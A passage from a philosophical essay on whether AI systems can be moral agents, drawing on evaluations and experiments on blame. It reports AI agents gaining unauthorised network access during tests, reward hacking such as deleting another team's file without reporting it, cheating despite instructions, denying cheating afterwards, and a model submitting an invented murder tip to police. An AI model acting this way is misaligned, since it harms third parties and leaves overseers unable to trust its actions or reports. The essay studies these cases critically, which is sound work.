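But a model may not be able to decide how much care to take, because whoever runs it can often set how much it reasons before answering. When Kelly and colleagues lowered this setting from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for sixteen correct answers on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A customer who chooses the low setting to save money therefore partly controls whether the model gets things right. This case fits well with Vargas's idea that capacities vary with circumstances.

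Gudmunsen doesn't say how reliable a capacity must be for R(x) to include it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, would give at least one correct answer in sixteen for 98.8% of the families, but all sixteen correct for only 18.6%. The weakest and strongest models therefore have almost the same range if one success is enough for a capacity, but very different ranges if a capacity has to be dependable. Requiring dependability is closer to Brink and Nelkin's standard of competence.

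These results do not show that people are more consistent than models. Human raters answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final families correctly on a single try, below the best models' scores, and nobody tested the raters repeatedly on the same question. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen prompts that some model had failed and at least three out of four raters had solved, which favoured people.

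Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and many involved partly hidden objects. A household robot that relied on such a model might fail the knowledge condition because it didn't see a puddle behind a chair, even if it could reason well about puddles. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different. None of the questions was about morality, but a model that made this mistake with moral questions would give the standard verdict on a familiar dilemma even after someone had changed the most important fact.

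### Knowing that an action is real

An AI agent sometimes can't easily tell whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases during security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

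A soldier who shoots a man has a good excuse if his officers told him the figure was a dummy, but a weaker one if the figure waved first. Similarly, whether Claude had an excuse depends on what it could reasonably have noticed, which can be hard to establish even with a full record of its actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after a separate incident in its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

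This makes the knowledge condition harder to apply to software agents than to the floor robot, which works on real floors. If an agent had learned to suspect that everything was a test, the suspicion might excuse whatever it did, or the agent might be reckless for acting on it.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Freire and colleagues separate an AI system's observable behavior from the capacities that people infer from it, and treat moral competence as one capacity that good performance doesn't establish. Julia Haas and colleagues draw a similar line in a roadmap for evaluating the moral competence of language models, published in *Nature* in 2026. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and has moral competence if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. One obstacle to testing for competence is that a model may imitate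 moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

The breadth condition requires something closer to competence than to merely giving appropriate answers. A model could answer appropriately about promises, secrets, money and child care by imitating what people have written about each, and so appear to have a wide range on a test that counted appropriate answers. Testers can make imitation less likely to succeed by changing the morally relevant details of a case until it no longer resembles anything people have discussed, just as an examiner could vary who was coming down the robot's corridor.

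In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested whether moral training carries over to new cases. They began with 680 two-option dilemmas, chosen because human annotators had disagreed about them. They used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to determine which option each of three moral theories would favour. Utilitarianism is concerned with achieving the best outcome, deontology with duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics with what an act shows about the agent's character. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two theories favoured sparing him.

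An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. They used 119 of these to train a small language model and 50 others to test it, with a separate training run for each theory. The model earned three points for choosing the option that fitted the target theory and lost one for choosing the other. It could earn up to two more points for using words associated with the theory.

On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 about halfway through training and then declined. The virtue ethics score never rose above its starting value of 0.586. These scores compare how well the model's choices fit each of the three theories, so 0.964 doesn't mean that it chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. The scores of 0.964, 0.657 and 0.586 are also the best that each model reached at any point in training, so they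 somewhat overstate how well the models did.

The model may also have learned a cruder rule than a moral theory. In several of the dilemmas that An and Du print, the first option is to hold back and the second is something drastic, such as killing the enemy or helping a dying parent to commit suicide. The first option was labelled the deontological choice in about 75% of dilemmas, but the utilitarian choice in only about 59%. A model could therefore raise its utilitarian score somewhat by learning to prefer drastic options.

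If the model did learn the theories, the experiment gives some support to the idea that moral responsiveness is general by nature, since training on 119 dilemmas changed its choices in 50 others. But it also supports Gudmunsen's argument about design. An and Du could push the same starting model towards utilitarian or deontological choices by changing what they rewarded. On Gudmunsen's account, their choice of reward looks like the causal source of the model's decisions, in which case the model isn't responsible for them. Keshet would add that the model had not committed itself to either theory.

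### Following rules when cheating is easier

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. Evidence about what agents do comes from tests of "reward hacking", in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It finished without reporting the deletion.

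A human employee who did this would probably be to blame. The agent had control over the deletion, and there was an obvious moral reason to check with the other team first. This kind of case happens in ordinary offices, unlike a dilemma about a wounded enemy.

Kelly and colleagues tested several of the same models, so one can compare how consistently a model answers easy questions with how often it cheats:

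| Model | Families with all sixteen answers right (Kelly and colleagues) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

The most consistent model cheated least and the least consistent cheated most, but the models in between don't follow this pattern neatly. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally consistent, yet Hydrogen cheated more than four times as often. A model's ability to do tasks reliably seems partly separate from whether it follows the rules while doing them. The cheating rates are rough, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself,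 but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

A low rate of cheating doesn't show why an agent followed the rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined this by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and the third also listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models the instructions sometimes increased cheating.

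The models clearly responded, but possibly not to a moral reason. A child who stops hitting his sister only because he would lose his pudding, for example, is responding to a threat. The strictest instructions combined a threat with a clearer explanation of what counted as cheating, so it is unclear which helped.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents have disobeyed instructions not to cheat while mentioning them in their reasoning. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity, as in the case of Fred, who knows why he should go to the wedding but stays at home out of fear. However, nobody has identified anything in the agents that corresponds to Fred's fear, and an agent might mention an instruction without recognising it as a reason.

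The AI Security Institute had models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits and counted going outside those limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it. They described it as wrong less than half of the time and often said it was allowed.

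The Institute thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. A model that misunderstood the limits may have an excuse under the knowledge condition, but one that understood them and denied breaking them would be dishonest, if a model can be dishonest. Both would do badly on Nyholm's test of responsible agency, because neither could take in the criticism and then defend itself honestly or change its behaviour.

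Other agents can also influence whether an agent cheats. In Vaid's 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too, while agents working alone rarely did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions from teammates.

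Teenagers also give in to their friends, as in Brink and Nelkin's example of peer pressure, and we don't conclude that they lack moral agency. The small effect of rejection is more telling, because on McGeer and Pettit's view, disapproval helps people become sensitive to new reasons. The agents seem to have learned from the rejected cheats that cheating was possible, but not that it was unwelcome. But a label on a submission is a very weak form of disapproval, and a stronger one might have worked better.

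### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It was not working for a customer. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in information. The model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about one of the cases. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

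The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that they learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) emphasised that months had passed before anyone told them.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The police statement mentioned victims' grieving families and said technology companies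 "must take all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information.

If a temporary worker who had been told to try out some websites invented an eyewitness account of a murder, we would blame the worker, and probably also the manager who gave such a careless instruction. The model's case is less clear. Anthropic's setup led it to a random page and required it to do something there, but the model seems to have come up with the false account itself. It could have left the form blank or stopped before sending it. It is much harder to say whether it knew that the form was real and that detectives might waste time on the answer. The page was plainly about real killings, but the task was to produce examples, which might suggest that the answers would have no consequences.

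Even if the model met both conditions, it was in a poor position to answer for what it had done. A language model doesn't normally remember earlier sessions, so anyone who questioned Haiku 4.5 in October would have had to show it the record from July. It could then have explained the tip only from that record, and the AI Security Institute's results suggest that its explanation might not have been reliable. Anthropic could explain the test, apologise for it and change the training. In practice the company answered for the tip, and the police directed their demands at companies.

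Haiku 4.5 could fill in forms on a vast number of websites, but that number, like the hotel robot's 500 rooms, is weak evidence of how wide its range of responsibilities was. A request for information about a murder calls for honesty in a way that a form for testing a printer does not. If the model treated both simply as boxes to fill in, it may have had no range of responsibilities.

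## Experiments on how people assign responsibility to machines

The Philadelphia police held a company accountable for what its model did. In experiments, many people also blame the machine. Gudmunsen claims that people ordinarily think moral agents can be responsible. He cites no evidence for this, but psychologists have collected some.

### Robovie and the prize

In 2012, 40 undergraduates each spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, as Kahn, Kanda and colleagues reported in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*. Robovie gave a lesson on bonsai, complimented the student and made a dry joke, according to Kahn and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013). It then ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize and got the score wrong, which cost the student the money.

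Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said it was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). With only 40 students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. According to a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, students held Robovie less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

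Comparing Robovie with a vending machine seems to be only a weak test of breadth. Robovie had just done several things and a vending machine does one, but Robovie also had a humanoid body and a sense of humour, and either could explain the difference. Human operators in another room were also controlling the robot, as Time pointed out, so about two thirds of the students had blamed a machine that made no decisions.

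### GPT-4's moral judgements

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked what people think of a machine's moral reasoning. The 286 American adults in the final sample each read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote one passage in each pair. An undergraduate wrote the other, which the researchers had picked as the best answer from a group of 68 students.

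Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written some of them. On a scale where 10 meant preferring the same source in every pair, GPT-4 led by 3.0 for intelligence, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue, with no difference in compassion. After learning that a chatbot had written half of the passages, participants correctly identified the chatbot's about 71% of the time. GPT-4 passed the comparative version of the Moral Turing Test but failed the original, in which participants must be unable to tell which passages are the machine's.

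Many participants said they had recognized GPT-4's answers by their word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the answers' apparent superiority to style. Participants couldn't question either author, and GPT-4 gave only one answer per case.

More importantly for moral agency, only seven participants had guessed that a machine might be involved when they made the comparisons, so the others were attributing virtue to an imagined person. When the researchers later asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, answers averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. That question is more relevant to moral agency, but someone could give a high answer while thinking only that the company should pay for mistakes.

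### Roombas, cars and chatbots

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, surveyed 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Each person saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers averaged the two ratings to measure moral agency.

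An adult human scored 94 and a dinner plate scored 9. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored 23, the lowest of any AI system and about the same as a crab. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored 55, the highest of the machines and close to a chimpanzee's score.

ChatGPT scored below the car, which can only drive, and below Wysa, a chatbot for mental health support. If people judged mainly by breadth, ChatGPT should have scored above both. People may have been thinking about how badly each machine could hurt someone, since a car can kill and a bad counsellor can do great damage. The question about harming a person would encourage this. But these machines differ in many other ways, and Ladak and colleagues didn't set out to vary breadth, so the ranking is only weak evidence that people ignore breadth.

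The survey gives Gudmunsen some support. The correlation between the two ratings in the combined score was roughly 0.7, judging by the reliability that Ladak and colleagues report for that score. So when people thought it would be wrong for something to harm a person, they usually also thought that thing could deserve to be held responsible.

### Wrongdoing without much blame

A 2021 experiment counts against him. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version had those concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also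 had something like emotions, and had learned what distress is by running low on battery.

Participants blamed the simplest robot less than the other two, and adding emotions made no clear difference. Yet they thought all three had acted about equally wrongly. This resembles Floridi and Sanders's view that a machine can do wrong without being responsible. The result doesn't settle the matter, because "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the fertiliser" might just mean that the decision was a poor one. We can likewise say that a chess program was wrong to give up its queen without accusing it of moral wrongdoing.

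Jarvis had the same job in all three versions, and people blamed it more when it understood more. That fits the suggestion that moral reasons matter more than the number of things a machine can do. But the simplest robot lacked several abilities at once, so we can't tell which missing abilities led people to blame it less. Its description is also slightly incoherent, because Jarvis knows there is a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Participants may have concluded that it didn't really know about the risk.

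### Hellström's prediction

Hellström expected people to start blaming robots as the robots gained more autonomous power. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) in effect partly tests this. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the low-autonomy story, the user tells the system to hack the accounts. In the medium-autonomy story, the user asks it to make money and the system chooses hacking. In the high-autonomy story, the system itself decides to accumulate money to gain influence. Participants rated the blame from 0 to 100.

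| AI system's autonomy | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 74 | 50 |
| High | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI system rose by 26 points between the low-autonomy and medium-autonomy stories and then levelled off. Hellström's prediction held for the first increase in autonomy but not the second. Perhaps people mainly wanted to know who had chosen to commit the crime, and the machine already made that choice in the medium story.

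A survey in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) also found that respondents assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous machines than to supervised ones. But they mostly thought the machines were unaware of their actions, which is hard to reconcile with the knowledge condition. They may have meant something weaker by "responsible" than philosophers do, or not noticed the tension.

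Carro and Lagnado varied only how independently the system acted, not how many things it could do. The system was a general-purpose AI in all of their stories, and they left comparisons between types of AI to future research.

### The same act by a person and a machine

In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an earlier paper by Kneer and Stuart, also found that people blamed a robot somewhat less than a human for the same decision in nearly every version of the story. Strangely, they tended to blame the robot less when its decision did harm than when it didn't.

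Other researchers have found little or no gap between how much people blame humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found across three studies that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, studied 298 people's reactions to AI and human therapists after a bad outcome. According to Carro and Lagnado, blame for the two was fairly similar. People can apparently blame a machine almost as much as a human even when, like a therapy program, it has a much narrower role.

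*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments in which people rated the moral agency of AI and human drivers on six questions, each with a five-point scale. In one, 254 people read about a car that would hit either one pedestrian or two. The average rating was 3.01 for the AI driver and 3.37 for the human driver. In the other, 269 people read about a car on a cliff road that could either run over two pedestrians or swerve off the cliff and kill the person in the driver's seat. The averages were 3.06 for the AI and 3.52 for the human.

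These differences are smaller than the effect of what the driver chose:

| Choice on the cliff road | AI driver | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves off the cliff | 3.30 | 4.34 |
| Runs over the pedestrians | 2.80 | 2.68 |

The man who saved himself scored no higher than the AI that did the same, and lower than the AI that swerved. He was as much a moral agent as the man who sacrificed himself, but people admired his choice less. The questions seem to have measured approval as well as moral agency, so the gap in scores between humans and machines may partly reflect dislike of leaving such decisions to an AI.

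### Blaming the machine for one's own mistakes

How responsible a machine seems can also depend on who stands to gain. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three experiments with 1,259 people in total. In one, 391 Americans imagined that either they or a stranger called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to an "assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. They also imagined a version in which a calmer mode avoided the accident. On average, they rated the car's agency 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning it themselves and 3.5 when they imagined Alex owned it.

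Dong and Bocian interpret this as people attributing more responsibility to AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. However, they used perceived agency as a proxy for responsibility instead of asking how much the car was to blame. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. Participants imagined that they or a stranger had kept $8 of a $10 sum after consulting Delphi, an AI adviser on moral questions. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated themselves at −12 and the stranger at −21 if Delphi had called the split ethical. If Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves more harshly, at −18 compared with −13 for the stranger. So they judged themselves more leniently than the stranger only when they could share the responsibility with the AI. Nobody in these experiments had done anything wrong, and people who feel real guilt might judge differently.

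Superficial details may also affect how people assign blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more for wrongs such as racist photo-tagging if they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Joo sometimes encouraged this perception by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. When participants had to divide the blame, they also tended to blame the company less, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*.

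In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two cases each from a set of four, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault, as real juries often must. After some training in what counts as legal fault, 36% of the jurors assigned part of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, instead of the company that deployed the system, in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates it.

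The jurors' first answer could therefore be expensive for a person whose voice a scammer has cloned. Nearly two thirds of the jurors never blamed the AI, even though the form included that option.

### An experiment on breadth

No published experiment appears to have varied how many tasks or roles a machine has and then measured how responsible people think it is. It would not be hard to run one. Suppose a robot leaves a corridor wet and a visitor breaks a wrist. Each participant reads one of four versions:

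| Version | Jobs | Moral reasons the robot can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaning floors | Risk of injury |
| 2 | Cleaning floors | Risk of injury, promises, privacy, fairness |
| 3 | Twelve household and office jobs | Risk of injury |
| 4 | Twelve household and office jobs | Risk of injury, promises, privacy, fairness |

The robot should look the same in every version, have the same amount of supervision and be equally good at noticing wet floors. Participants would rate how much the robot is to blame for the broken wrist. They would then say whether its actions can be morally right or wrong, a question that avoids the term "moral agent" because few people use it. Finally, they would choose from a list of other wrongs, such as breaking a promise, the ones the robot could ever be to blame for. The answers would give a popular estimate of R(x), the set of actions for which the robot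 could be responsible.

If people implicitly accept the breadth condition, they should be more willing to say that the twelve-job robot's actions can be right or wrong than that the floor robot's can, even if they blame both equally for the wrist injury. If they care more about understanding, their judgments should depend on the list of moral reasons, not the number of jobs. They might also blame the floor robot more, because keeping the floor safe was its only job.

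With about 800 participants, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the number of jobs as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. They should use several different accidents, in case the result is specific to wet floors. They should also ask how intelligent the robot seems, because people may blame a robot with twelve jobs more because they assume it is more intelligent. One extra version could describe a highly intelligent floor robot that predicts drying times from the weather. Another could describe a robot that cleans 500 identical rooms, to test whether people's judgments depend on the number of rooms or the number of kinds of work. Varying the number of jobs from one to twelve in small steps would show whether people's answers jump at some threshold or change gradually.

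### From blaming to deserving blame

If most people regarded only the twelve-job robot as a moral agent, that would be some evidence that the breadth condition describes the ordinary concept of moral agency. This would help Gudmunsen, who starts from that concept. But it wouldn't show that the floor robot lacked anything it needed to deserve blame for the wrist injury.

People also use "responsible" loosely. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes research in which participants held a driver's AI assistant partly responsible for what happened while insisting that it was only a tool. They gave it credit for good outcomes more often than blame for bad ones. Presumably they did not think the tool was a moral agent, so a high responsibility rating doesn't by itself show that people see a machine as one.

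Some of the influences on blame in these experiments have nothing to do with what a machine deserves. Owning a car doesn't make it more responsible, and neither does giving a photo-tagging program a hobby. Anyone who thinks, like Gogoshin, that responsibility depends on how people actually hold one another responsible will take the results more seriously. But that practice also includes correcting one another and withdrawing blame after learning more. Researchers could have told the students who blamed Robovie about the operators in the other room, then asked again who had cheated them. Any student who switched the blame to the operators would have been admitting that the first answer was a mistake.
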